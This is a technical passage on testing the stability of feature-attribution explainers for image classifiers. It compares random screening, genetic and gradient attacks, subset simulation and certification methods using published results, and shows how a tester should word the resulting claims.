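Increasing the budget will not always expose a failed search. ZOO, the nearly harmless attack on XGBoost, estimates slopes by changing each feature slightly and observing the output. A tree model's output is constant between its thresholds, so nearly all the estimated slopes are zero and the attack moves more or less at random. When Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, the result did not change, which a tester could easily have mistaken for convergence. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced average accuracy to 36% with only 150 queries per input. If a gradient search finds perfect stability, the tester should check the size of the slopes and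 try a method that does not use them.

Broken constraints are easier to detect. The tester should save the final input in its normal format, then run the original model on the saved version and check the class and the distance from the seed. She should save it first because steps of half a unit can produce pixel values that a standard image file cannot store, and rounding them may undo the failure or change the class.

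Whoever runs the search also has to check whether the input could exist. In Mia and Pritom's genetic attack, some features ended up far above the values in the original data. Their black-box attack produced decimals for the length of a website's domain name, which has to be a whole number. Testing such an input reveals nothing about ordinary use, and an attacker could not submit it. A genetic algorithm can avoid the problem by mutating features only to permitted values. A gradient search has to round its answer and then check that the explanation still fails.

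If an explainer is random, a long search will pick out explanations that are poor by chance as well as bad inputs. Suppose that repeated LIME explanations of the same image have correlations with the reference that average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these correlations are roughly normal, the lowest of 500,000 will be about 0.33, which is below the cut-off of 0.4. The search would then report a failure even if no perturbation had any effect. If the correlation returns to about 0.8 when the tester re-explains the input that the search found, the failure came from LIME's sampling.

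## Results and costs when both methods test the same explainers

Huang and colleagues gave random sampling and their genetic algorithm the same budget of 500,000 explained variants per seed. They recorded the largest change in the explanation that each method found, measured by max-sensitivity, the Euclidean distance between the seed's scores and the variant's. The table gives averages over 100 seeds.

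| Images | Mean squared difference, genetic search | Mean squared difference, random sampling | Distance, genetic search | Distance, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.549 | 0.271 | 36.1 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 42.4 | 0.589 | 328 | 38.5 |
| CelebA | 3.204 | 0.013 | 192 | 11.3 |

The genetic search found larger changes on all three datasets. Measured by mean squared difference, they were 6 times as large on MNIST, 72 times as large on CIFAR10 and 246 times as large on CelebA. Squaring exaggerates these ratios, which are 2.4, 8.5 and 17 when measured by distance.

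The lead grows with the number of features, which is 1,024 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR10 and 12,288 for CelebA. This may be because a failure requires many pixels to change together, which rarely happens in random draws. The networks and radii also differ between datasets, so they may contribute too.

Random sampling can still bound how often large discrepancies occur, which the genetic search cannot do. After 500,000 uniform draws from the ball around a seed, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 6 in a million such draws would exceed the largest discrepancy she saw. The much larger discrepancies that the genetic search found therefore come from a very small part of the ball.

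### Severe failures that random draws almost never reach

Huang and colleagues also compared networks trained in five ways, using the genetic search to find the worst case and subset simulation to estimate the failure probability. Gradient regularisation penalises large input gradients during training. Hessian regularisation penalises large second derivatives, which determine how fast the gradient changes with the input. Adversarial training uses images perturbed to cause misclassification.

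The table covers failures in which the prediction stays the same and the explanation changes. Each cell gives the lowest correlation the genetic search found, followed by $\ln P_F$, both averaged over 100 seeds. Stable explanations have a high correlation and a very negative $\ln P_F$.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 / −3.87 | 0.02 / −18.63 | 0.08 / −21.58 |
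| Gradient regularisation | 0.10 / −15.69 | 0.01 / −21.77 | 0.06 / −70.22 |
| Hessian regularisation | 0.17 / −21.27 | 0.08 / −99.20 | 0.09 / −100 |
| Both regularisers | 0.20 / −23.79 | 0.06 / −98.49 | 0.06 / −100 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 / −28.67 | 0.25 / −100 | 0.55 / −100 |

The two measures rank the five networks in the same order on MNIST but diverge on CelebA. There, Hessian regularisation lowers the estimated failure probability from about 4 in 10 billion to the lowest value the method can report ($\ln P_F = -100$), but the genetic search still drives the correlation down to 0.09, almost as low as on the ordinary network. Gradient regularisation also lowers the failure probability, but the worst case gets slightly worse.

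A simple model shows how both results can be right. Suppose an explanation fails once the perturbation is close enough to a particular pattern of raised and lowered pixels. Let $s_i$ be 1 where the pattern raises feature $i$ and −1 where it lowers it, and measure the match by

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{12288} s_i \delta_i.$$

If each $\delta_i$ is uniform between $-r$ and $r$, then $T$ has mean zero and standard deviation $r\sqrt{12288/3} = 64r$. Its largest possible value is $12288r$, or 192 standard deviations. If failure begins at 14 standard deviations, $\ln P_F$ is about −102 by the normal approximation, which is below the floor. An optimiser can still reach that threshold by moving every feature in the right direction, 7% of the way to the edge of the ball. The failure can also be severe as soon as it begins, because a ReLU network's gradients jump between linear pieces.

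The estimate could also be too low, because subset simulation may have missed failures before it reached its floor. The genetic search found failures on at least some seeds, but its results do not measure how much of the ball fails. Even a failing region with sides 99% as long as the ball's would occupy only $0.99^{12288} \approx e^{-123}$ of the ball's volume, so a tester cannot judge the probability from how large the region looks.

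The worst-case column is also limited because the genetic search stops near a correlation of zero. Correlations of 0.06 and 0.09 are both close to that limit, so a search that continued into negative correlations, towards opposite explanations, might separate the networks better.

#### What the averages can hide

Averaging $\ln P_F$ over seeds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of $P_F$, which can hide a few seeds that fail often. How much it can hide depends on the average. An average of exactly −100 means that every seed reached the floor, assuming the program records all lower estimates as −100. With an average of −99.20, the values for the 100 seeds add up to only 80 more than if every seed were at the floor. Even if a single seed accounts for that whole difference, its $\ln P_F$ is −20, or about 2 failures in a billion.

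The average of −98.49 allows more variation among seeds. One seed could fail on half of its variants while almost all the others stay at the floor. The arithmetic mean of the failure probabilities would then be 0.5%, while the geometric mean would be about $2 \times 10^{-43}$. Reporting the highest failure probability among the seeds would show whether this happened.

An average correlation can also hide failures. Adversarial training on CelebA gives an average of 0.55, above the cut-off of 0.4, but up to three quarters of the seeds could be below 0.4 if the rest were close to 1.

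The choice of seeds may also greatly affect the results. In their test of sampling efficiency, Huang and colleagues averaged over ten CIFAR10 seeds and obtained a log probability of −0.79, or 45%. Over 100 seeds, the figure for the ordinary CIFAR10 network was −18.63, or 8 in a billion. They do not say whether the two experiments used the same explainer, but if so, the ten seeds were very unlike the hundred.

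#### Whether the table tests explainers at all

Kiourti and colleagues want a test that isolates the explainer. The training table is a poor test by that standard, because only the network varies. Huang and colleagues accept much of this argument. They attribute instability to the model's geometry and conclude that the best remedy is training a more robust model.

These remedies can lower a model's test accuracy. Adversarial training reduced it from 87.8% to 70.3% on CIFAR10 and from 91.7% to 78.9% on CelebA. Hessian regularisation reduced it less, to 77.9% on CIFAR10 and 90.4% on CelebA. A bank or hospital might reasonably prefer the more accurate model and look for a more stable explainer instead.

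### Which explainers come out best

When the prediction stays the same, integrated gradients do well on both measures. On 100 MNIST seeds, Huang and colleagues found that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the most stable of five explainers. Input × gradient did badly, as did guided backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back through the network. The researchers attribute the stability of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to their use of a reference input, which makes them depend less on the gradient at a single point.

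They also tested four explainers on four CIFAR10 networks. Each cell again gives the lowest correlation found and $\ln P_F$.

| Network | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.017 / −20.3 | 0.038 / −45.1 | 0.004 / −35.9 | 0.021 / −21.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.055 / −12.8 | 0.117 / −35.0 | 0.052 / −16.0 | 0.071 / −8.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.077 / −14.4 | 0.123 / −53.5 | 0.113 / −47.5 | 0.021 / −44.3 |
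| DLA | 0.074 / −8.5 | 0.095 / −28.7 | 0.008 / −4.3 | 0.093 / −9.8 |

Both measures rank integrated gradients first on every network. The other three explainers form twelve pairs across the four networks, and the two measures order only six of those pairs the same way, which is no better than chance. On ResNet20, for example, GradCAM has the worst single failure but the second-lowest failure probability.

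On a larger network, Wide ResNet-50-2 trained on ImageNet, both measures ranked the explainers in the same order. From most to least stable, they were FullGrad (which combines gradient maps from all the layers), GradCAM, integrated gradients, input × gradient and Extremal Perturbation. This test used only 20 photographs. GradCAM also ranked above integrated gradients, which it never did on CIFAR10, so a ranking from one network does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

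The ranking was different for the other type of failure, where the prediction changes but the explanation does not. On the ImageNet network, input × gradient and integrated gradients did better than FullGrad and GradCAM by both measures. The genetic search found misclassified variants whose explanations had a correlation with the original of 0.94 for GradCAM and 0.46 for input × gradient, the latter below the cut-off of 0.6. An explainer whose explanations change little in general may also change them little when the prediction changes. This would account for the results of FullGrad and GradCAM, but not for those of Extremal Perturbation, which did worst on both types of failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that no explainer was best against both types.

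#### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP failed so often on MNIST that a search was hardly necessary. Between 63% and 73% of random variants kept the seed's prediction but had explanations whose correlation with the seed's explanation was below 0.4. Taking more samples per explanation did not help. LIME's failure rate was 63% with 50 samples and 73% with 500.

Much of this instability came from the step that divides an image into groups of pixels. When Huang and colleagues reused the seed image's groups for every variant, LIME's failure probability on MNIST fell from 69% to about 1 in 700 trillion. On CelebA it fell from 1.7% to the floor, and the lowest correlation rose from almost zero to 0.35. Without this comparison, a tester could easily have blamed LIME's linear model for the instability.

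The two methods diverge most in the study on the corresponding CIFAR10 result. With fixed groups, $\ln P_F$ is −100, but the genetic search still found a correlation of 0.0004. The failure may be real but very rare, or subset simulation may have missed it.

The running times raise some doubt about the estimates. With 2,500 inputs per level and 250 Markov steps, reaching the floor takes about 27 million explainer calls. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for LIME on CelebA, this would take 230 days for a single photograph. They presumably used smaller samples or shorter chains for these tests, and either would make the estimates less reliable.

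### A gradient attack compared with random noise

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared their own explainer, ERIG, with established ones under both random noise and a gradient attack.

ERIG belongs to the same family as integrated gradients. These explainers follow a path from the baseline to the input in small steps. At step $k$ the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$, and the explainer divides this change among the features:

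$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i\big(g^{(k)}\big)\,\delta f^{(k)},$$

where $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient at that step. Integrated gradients use weights roughly proportional to the gradient, and a variant called IDGI uses its square. ERIG uses

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly ERIG spreads the credit, and Myana and colleagues mostly set it to 3.

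For the random test, Myana and colleagues drew 50 perturbations for each of 100 ImageNet photographs and kept the largest change in the explanation. The attack started from three random points and took 100 steps from each, increasing the angle between the explanations while penalising any change in the predicted class. If the class had changed at the end, the program shrank the perturbation until the original class returned. For ReLU networks, the attack used a smoothed model to choose its steps, but they measured the results on the original network.

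The table shows the relative change in the explanation divided by the relative change in the input, first under random noise and then under attack. Lower values mean the explanation is more stable.

| Network | Integrated gradients | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 → 117.3 | 18.7 → 65.5 | 1.07 → 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 → 65.0 | 12.7 → 77.8 | 1.27 → 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 → 40.6 | 16.0 → 39.7 | 2.20 → 11.1 |
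| ViT-Base | 20.6 → 52.3 | 15.9 → 58.3 | 4.95 → 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 → 65.5 | 13.4 → 65.7 | 1.60 → 4.07 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 → 77.7 | 13.1 → 62.0 | 0.76 → 1.90 |

ERIG is the most stable of the three explainers on every network in both tests. Under random noise, IDGI is more stable than integrated gradients on all six networks, but under attack integrated gradients is more stable on three of them, though only just on EVA-02. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment, too, the same explainer came first in both tests but the order of the others differed.

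Random noise can also miss most of an explainer's instability. On EfficientNet, ERIG's score is 11 times as high under attack as under random noise, so a tester who relied on the 50 random draws would have thought ERIG far more stable than it is.

In three cells of the table, the attack did less damage than random noise. It may have stopped at local optima. The result could also arise because the attack maximises an angle while the table reports a ratio, or because the attack figures are medians over the photographs while the random ones may be means. A tester could include the random draws among the attack's candidates, which would at least guarantee that the attack scored no lower than random noise on each photograph.

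#### How much of ERIG's lead is real

Myana and colleagues report improvements of up to four orders of magnitude over integrated gradients, but the size of the improvement depends on how change is measured. On ResNet101 under random noise, ERIG's explanations change about 8,000 times less than those of integrated gradients when measured by distance, but 28 times less when measured relative to the size of the scores. Most of the 8,000-fold difference therefore comes from ERIG's scores being smaller.

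An explainer can also be stable because it barely distinguishes between features. With $\tau = 3$, a feature whose derivative is 0.5 gets only 9% more weight than one whose derivative is zero, because $e^{0.25/3} \approx 1.09$. If most derivatives are small, ERIG gives nearly the same score to every pixel, so any two such maps point in almost the same direction. The attack looks for a large angle between maps and can then find only small ones. Pearson correlation would be a harder test because it subtracts the average score first.

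ERIG did about as well as the best alternatives when Myana and colleagues removed or restored pixels in order of their scores, so its ranking of pixels carries information. But those tests use only the ranking, and a nearly uniform map can rank pixels well. Myana and colleagues also chose the temperature after measuring stability and fidelity at a range of values on three of the six networks. A test by another group, with the temperature fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

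#### The explainers left out of the attack

The attack covered only three of the six explainers in the random test. Myana and colleagues excluded Guided IG, which adjusts its path to avoid large gradients, because its discrete choices make its scores jump, so a gradient search has no reliable slope to follow. They excluded Blur IG, which uses blurred copies of the input as its path, because differentiating it would take too much computation. They gave no reason for excluding SmoothGrad, but attacking it would take a lot of computation because it averages over 50 noisy copies.

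As a result, this study does not show whether ERIG is more stable than those three in the worst case. The genetic algorithm needs no derivatives, so it could test all of them. Testing Guided IG would be slow, however, because it took 20 times as long per step as integrated gradients. Each point on its path depends on the one before, so a graphics card cannot process the points together.

### What each search costs

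Explainer calls are a convenient unit for comparing searches on one explainer, but the number of model evaluations per call differs greatly between explainers. The next table therefore converts calls into model evaluations per seed, assuming 50 steps for integrated gradients and 1,000 samples for LIME.

| Search | Explainer calls | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
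| Random draws, enough to show a failure rate of at most 1% if none fails | 299 | 299 | 14,950 | 299,000 |
| Gradient attack, three starts of 100 steps | 300 | 300 | 15,000 | Not applicable |
| Genetic search or random sampling, full budget | 500,000 | 500,000 | 25 million | 500 million |
| Subset simulation, MNIST average of 5 in a million | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | 156 million | 3.1 billion |
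| Subset simulation down to the floor | 27 million | 27 million | 1.3 billion | 27 billion |

Each evaluation is a forward and a backward pass for the two gradient methods but only a forward pass for LIME, so their counts are not quite comparable. The table also leaves out the extra passes that the gradient attack needs to differentiate each explanation.

Running times can differ considerably from these counts. On CelebA, Huang and colleagues' measurements imply that 500,000 explanations would take 31 seconds with input × gradient, 2.3 minutes with integrated gradients and 4.3 days with LIME. Integrated gradients took only about four times as long as input × gradient, probably because the graphics card processed many steps at once. LIME took 12,000 times as long as input × gradient, perhaps because it also divides each image into groups and fits a linear model. It makes sense to time a thousand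 explanations before choosing a search.

#### Running the search on many machines

Random draws do not depend on one another, so a tester with enough machines can explain all of them at once. A genetic search must finish each round before starting the next. If LIME takes ten minutes per explanation, as it once did on a large image network, 500 rounds take about three and a half days even with unlimited machines. The gradient attack needs 100 steps in sequence, but its three starts can run at the same time. Subset simulation is the hardest to speed up, with 1,250 consecutive Markov steps in the MNIST example and almost 11,000 to reach the floor. All of these methods can process different seeds in parallel.

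#### Access to the model

Random sampling, the genetic algorithm and subset simulation need only the prediction and explanation for each input the tester chooses. A tester could therefore use these methods through a company's web service if it allowed enough requests. The gradient attack needs access to the model's internals and a differentiable explainer. An outside auditor will rarely have both, but the model's developer usually will.

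#### Using the same inputs for several explainers

A tester can screen several explainers on the same random inputs. She then runs the model only once per input to check the prediction, and no explainer gets an easier sample than another. Integrated gradients, IDGI and ERIG follow the same path and differ only in how they weight the gradients along it, so she can compute all three explanations from one set of gradients. She can also store the explanations and apply a different cut-off later without calling the explainers again.

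An optimiser has to run separately for each explainer, because the input that most changes one explainer's output may not change another's. The inputs it finds are still worth testing on the other explainers, since each test takes one explainer call. If the same perturbed image changes the output of several explainers, the model is a likely cause.

#### The cost of finding one failure

If failures occur with probability $p$, random sampling needs $1/p$ explainer calls on average to find one. A genetic search that always uses its full budget of 500,000 calls therefore needs fewer calls than random sampling only if failures are rarer than 2 in a million and the search succeeds. For the gradient attack, the threshold is about 1 in 300, or somewhat higher counting the extra passes.

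The averages for the ordinarily trained networks fall on both sides of the genetic search's threshold. For an MNIST seed with $\ln P_F = -3.87$, about one draw in 48 gives a failure. For a CIFAR10 seed with $\ln P_F = -18.63$, finding a failure takes about 120 million draws. Those draws take three hours with input × gradient, while the full genetic search takes 45 seconds.

These figures are for a typical seed. A tester who wants to find a failure on any seed can need fewer draws if she spreads them over many seeds. If one seed in a hundred fails on half of its variants, she needs about 200 draws on average, even if the other seeds never fail.

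The number of failures found can also be misleading. A genetic search may produce hundreds of failing variants, but they descend from the same few parents and may all show the same fault. A hundred failures from random draws on different seeds take longer to collect when failures are rare, but they are better evidence of how the explainer fails in general.

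## What each result allows a tester to claim about an explainer

A tester can search for failed explanations by screening or by optimisation, and either method may or may not find one. Each of these four outcomes supports a different claim about the explainer.

| Outcome | Strongest valid claim | What the tester still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Screening finds failures | Failures exist, and their share of inputs from this source lies in a stated interval | How bad the worst failure is |
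| Screening finds none | At most a stated share of inputs from this source fail | Whether any input fails |
| Optimisation finds a failure | At least one allowed input fails, with at least this discrepancy | How common failures are |
| Optimisation finds none | This attack found no failure with this budget | Whether a stronger attack would |

### When a search finds a failure

If an explainer fails on 6 of 300 randomly drawn loan applications, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on applications from this source is between about 0.7% and 4.3%. She also knows that the worst failure is at least as bad as the worst she saw, but she can't tell from the sample how much worse it could be.

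A failure found by an optimiser proves only that such an input exists, but that can be enough. If a software company says its explanations hold for any change of up to 0.03 per pixel, a single image can refute that claim, even if the tester tried a dozen attacks or picked the seed by hand. Anyone with the model can check that the changed image is within 0.03 per pixel of the original and that its predicted class is the same, then compare the explanations for the two images.

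The image does not show how often the explainer fails. For the two-sensor alarm, an optimiser took three steps to reach the corner of the input space where the explanation fails, although only 8 in a million random inputs land there.

### When screening finds no failures

A tester who finds no failure in 299 random draws can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that source is at most 1%. She cannot claim that the explainer is stable, because at a 1% failure rate, a bank that makes 50,000 decisions a year would still give about 500 applicants a failed explanation.

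A low failure rate also does not limit how badly an explanation can fail. On photographs of faces, Huang and colleagues' genetic search reduced the correlation almost to zero for networks whose estimated failure probability was too low for their method to report.

### When an attack finds no failures

An attack can fail because there are no inputs on which the explanations fail or because the attack is too weak to find them. One way to tell which is to run the same attack on a model whose explanations should be easy to break. If it fails there too, its failure on other models is only weak evidence that their explanations are robust.

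*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, a working paper by Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), shows how much the strength of the attack matters. The researchers tested defences for GradCAM on small image networks trained on CIFAR10. Their attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 and tried to make the heatmap show a square. They used seven people's judgements of a sample of heatmaps to decide how closely a heatmap had to match the square for the attack to count as a success.

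One of the attacks tries to change the prediction as well as the heatmap. The simplest version pushes the network away from the correct class, and on undefended networks it produced the square for only 22.6% of images. The attack's objective has one term for the prediction and one for the explanation. As the network becomes more confident in a wrong class, the prediction term keeps growing and outweighs the explanation term. When Hahnemann and colleagues aimed for the most probable wrong class instead, the success rate rose to 99.3%. A developer who tested a defence with only the simple version would have seen the attack fail on about three quarters of images, even if the defence did nothing.

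The attack changed the predictions early, but the heatmaps kept getting closer to the square for at least 200 steps. The final tests used 500 steps. The researchers also retuned the step size and the balance between the two terms for every defended network, because a developer should expect an attacker to adapt to the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Square produced by an attack that keeps the prediction | Square produced by an attack on both |
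|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | below 0.1% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 22.2% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 31.1% |

PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are forms of ordinary adversarial training, which does not use explanations. ATEX and CRC are meant to protect explanations, but neither trains on worst-case perturbations (CRC uses random ones). Ordinary adversarial training did far better than both, but it reduced accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points.

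Hahnemann and colleagues also extended adversarial training to cover explanations, with mixed results. When they trained their version of PGD-AT against attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction, such attacks still produced the square for 99.9% of images. When they trained it against attacks on both the explanation and the prediction, the figure was 1.3%. Their version of TRADES, trained against attacks that keep the prediction, reduced the figure to 0.2% with an accuracy of 88.1%, better than any ordinary adversarial training, but its predictions remained easy to change.

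The low success rates are good evidence of robustness, because the same kind of attack almost always worked on undefended networks, but they don't prove that the other 99.7% of explanations are safe. They also cover only one target, the square. Under an attack designed to change the heatmap as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, the average correlation with the original heatmap was 0.86 for PGD-AT, compared with −0.47 without a defence. The standard deviation was 0.25, apparently across images, so some explanations probably still fell below a cut-off of 0.4.

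A network could pass all these tests by producing the same heatmap for every image. To check for this, Hahnemann and colleagues compared each defended network's heatmaps for clean images with those of the original network. The average correlation was 0.78 for TRADES and 0.34 for CRC. A user who relied on the original heatmaps would want to know how much CRC's differ, although the difference doesn't show that CRC's are wrong, since the network has changed too.

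The study covers one explainer, one network design and one dataset.

### Proving that no failure exists

A certificate can rule out explanation failures that an unsuccessful attack may have missed, because it covers every allowed input. Certificates are difficult to obtain for the models and explainers that people use.

#### Smoothing the model

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) introduced MuS, the alternative to sampling masks, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. MuS certifies that a prediction stays the same under every small addition to the selected features. They divide an image into 64 patches, and the explanation selects some of them. Their smoothed model averages over masks, and each patch is visible in a share $\lambda$ of those masks.

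Revealing one more patch makes a difference only under the masks that keep it, so no class's average probability can move by more than $\lambda$. The gap between the two most probable classes therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per patch. If their probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$ when only the selected patches are visible, the prediction holds for up to

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

additional patches. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this gives 2.8, which certifies two patches.

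The guarantee covers every choice of those two patches and involves no sampling error. Averaging over independent masks exactly would take $2^{64}$ evaluations, but the argument requires only that each patch appear in the right share of masks. Xue and colleagues therefore construct 64 masks that meet this condition and evaluate the model once for each. This made the method practical for ResNet50, a vision transformer and RoBERTa, although smoothing lowered accuracy most for ResNet50.

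The bound seems to be very conservative. With $\lambda = 1/8$, the formula can certify at most four of the 64 patches. Yet when Xue and colleagues attacked 250 explanations, the predictions often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the input. Part of this gap may come from a weak attack, since they used the strategy of ZOO, which had almost no effect on XGBoost in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to the bound, because it applies one limit on the model's sensitivity everywhere, even around inputs where the model is much less sensitive.

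This certificate applies to predictions and does not limit how much the attribution scores change between neighbouring inputs. A bank that wants the certificate has to use the smoothed model for its decisions.

#### Passing intervals through the network

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, certify the input gradient. They replace each feature with the range of values it can take in the perturbation ball, then work through the network forwards and backwards, calculating a range for every intermediate quantity. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each derivative. If every explanation within those limits differs from the original by less than the cut-off, no input in the ball can produce a failure.

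The alarm's output can be written as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Within a radius of 0.02 around the seed (1.00, 0.95), the difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.01 and 0.09, so the ReLU is always active and the gradient is (1, 0) throughout the ball. With a radius of 0.03, the difference ranges from −0.01 to 0.11, so each derivative could lie between 0 and 1. The method then gives no certificate, which is correct because the explanation can flip.

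The method can also fail to certify a stable explanation. Suppose the network first calculates $s = x_1 + x_2$ and then the difference as $2x_1 - s$. With a radius of 0.02, $2x_1$ ranges from 1.96 to 2.04 and $s$ from 1.91 to 1.99. Subtracting one range from the other gives −0.03 to 0.13, as if $2x_1$ could be at its lowest while $s$ was at its highest. The true range is still 0.01 to 0.09, but the method cannot rule out a flip. These errors can build up from layer to layer.

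The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes. Wicker and colleagues applied it to small networks, such as those for handwritten digits, which had two or four layers. Their largest inputs were colour images of skin conditions, with 2,352 features each. On the medical images, they could certify a useful share of explanations only after training the networks with a penalty on the width of the intervals. The penalty makes a network behave more linearly around each training example. It reduced accuracy by 5% on the skin images and 3% on chest X-rays.

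An attack and a certificate can both be inconclusive, as they were for an ordinary network for the chest X-rays. Its explanations held up well against attack, but the method could not certify them. Neither result proves that the explanations are stable, though they may well be.

#### Complete solvers

Given enough time, a complete solver finds a failure if one exists. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. The solver searches for a pattern that allows a failure, ruling out large groups of patterns together. If it rules out every pattern, it has proved that no failure exists. For the alarm with a radius of 0.02, no pattern allows a flip, because the second reading can gain at most 0.04 on the first and would need to gain more than 0.05.

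Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a solver called Marabou to find a set of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction within a chosen distance of the original input. They start with every feature fixed at its original value, then free the features one by one. If freeing a feature allows any input within that distance to change the prediction, they fix that feature again before trying the next. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation.

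The tests covered 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Earlier formal methods could explain networks with only a few tens of units. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of units, since 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible on/off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Each query had a time limit of 4,800 seconds, so an explanation, with one query per input, could take up to 6.7 hours. At that limit, querying every feature of a CIFAR10 image would take 171 days, assuming the solver could handle the network at all.

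If the solver runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature fixed. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary features. A tester should likewise treat a timeout as inconclusive.

These results don't show whether the scores from LIME or SHAP are right. A tester could fix the features that LIME scored highest and use the solver to check whether changing the others within the chosen distance can change the prediction. If it can't, the tester has proved that the fixed features are sufficient within that distance, but not that LIME's scores for them are right.

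| Method | What it guarantees | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Xue and colleagues) | The smoothed model's prediction survives small additions to the selected features | ResNet50, a vision transformer and RoBERTa | 64 model evaluations per smoothed prediction |
| Intervals (Wicker and colleagues) | The input gradient stays within stated limits across the ball | Small networks, up to 2,352 features | About four forward passes |
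| Complete solver (Huang and Marques-Silva) | The chosen features fix the prediction within a stated distance | 300 ReLU units, five features | Up to 4,800 seconds per query |

### A test that combines the methods

Suppose a tester draws 100 seeds at random from the inputs she cares about. She runs the explainer on 299 random variants around each seed, then starts a gradient attack from the variant with the largest discrepancy among those that keep the predicted class. If she keeps the sampled variants as candidates, the largest discrepancy she finds after the attack will be at least as large as the one she found by sampling.

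With 300 attack steps, each seed takes 600 explainer calls, or 60,000 across all seeds. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for integrated gradients on faces, these calls would take about 17 seconds, plus the time to differentiate the explanations during the attack. For LIME, she would replace the gradient attack with a genetic search, which takes much longer.

If a tester finds a failure for 60 of 100 seeds, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate is about 50% to 70%. Every seed the attack breaks is breakable, so the lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the share of breakable seeds in the population. The upper end is not an upper bound on that share, because a stronger attack might break some of the other 40.

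The lower bound remains valid even if the tester improves the attack while working on the same 100 seeds. She cannot break a seed that has no failure around it, so her count cannot exceed the number of breakable seeds in the sample. But the interval would no longer predict how well the attack works on new seeds. To predict that, she has to tune the attack on one set of seeds and count successes on another.

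Certificates can supply the missing upper bound. If she certifies 15 of the 40 unbroken seeds, at most 85 of the 100 are breakable. The exact 95% interval for 85 out of 100 ends at about 91%. She can then say with 95% confidence that between 50% and 91% of seeds in the population can be broken. She could try a stronger attack or a better certificate on the 25 seeds that remain undecided.

The screening also lets a tester estimate how often explanations fail under random changes. Variants of the same seed are not independent, so she can decide in advance to count only the first variant of each seed. If none of those 100 variants produces a failure, she can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3%.

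### Wording the result

A tester who has run such a test on a hospital's pneumonia model might report it like this:

> We tested integrated gradients (black baseline, 50 steps) on version 3 of the model, using 100 seeds drawn at random from the June chest X-rays that the model classified correctly. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation failed if the predicted class stayed the same but the correlation with the original explanation fell below 0.4. We changed each seed at random 299 times, having decided in advance to use only the first change to estimate the failure rate. None of the 100 first changes caused a failure, so with 95% confidence at most 3% of such random changes do. We then attacked each seed with three runs of 100 steps, one from the worst random variant and two from new random points. The attack succeeded on 60 of the 100 seeds (95% interval: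 50% to 70%). At least half of such X-rays can therefore be altered to make the explanation fail, and the true share may be higher because the attack may have missed failures. We did not test misclassified X-rays, rotated images, larger changes or other explainers.

Excluding seeds can change the result considerably. If the attack crashed on 20 of the 100 seeds and the tester left them out, she would report 60 out of 80, or 75%. Counting them as unbroken gives 60%, which is a valid lower bound. Misclassified X-rays are different because she excluded them before drawing the seeds, so her claim does not cover them.

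The tester should also state how the result depends on the budget. If the attack broke 45 seeds after one run, 55 after two and 60 after three, further runs would probably break more.

### Ordinary users and manipulators

A radiologist whose scans contain ordinary noise needs to know the failure rate, which the tester should estimate using realistic changes. The attack's 60% figure would alarm her unnecessarily if almost none of those failures occur by chance. But random changes to individual pixels imitate a scanner's faults poorly, so the 3% limit in the sample report is useful only if her scans vary in that way.

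Someone worried about manipulation needs the attack result instead. A low failure rate gives little protection against a person who can keep trying. If failures occur on 1% of random variants, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of finding one, and a person who can run an optimiser doesn't have to rely on random attempts. The claim that at least half of X-rays can be altered to make the explanation fail is therefore a reason not to rely on explanations to prevent fraud. If the attack had failed on every X-ray, only a certificate could have ruled out manipulation, and only for the changes it covers. Rotating an image by a few degrees can easily move it outside the perturbation ball that a certificate covers.

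The test's criterion also has to match the manipulator's aim. A tester who requires the prediction to stay the same would never find an input that produces a wrong prediction with an innocent-looking explanation.

### When the inputs or the model change

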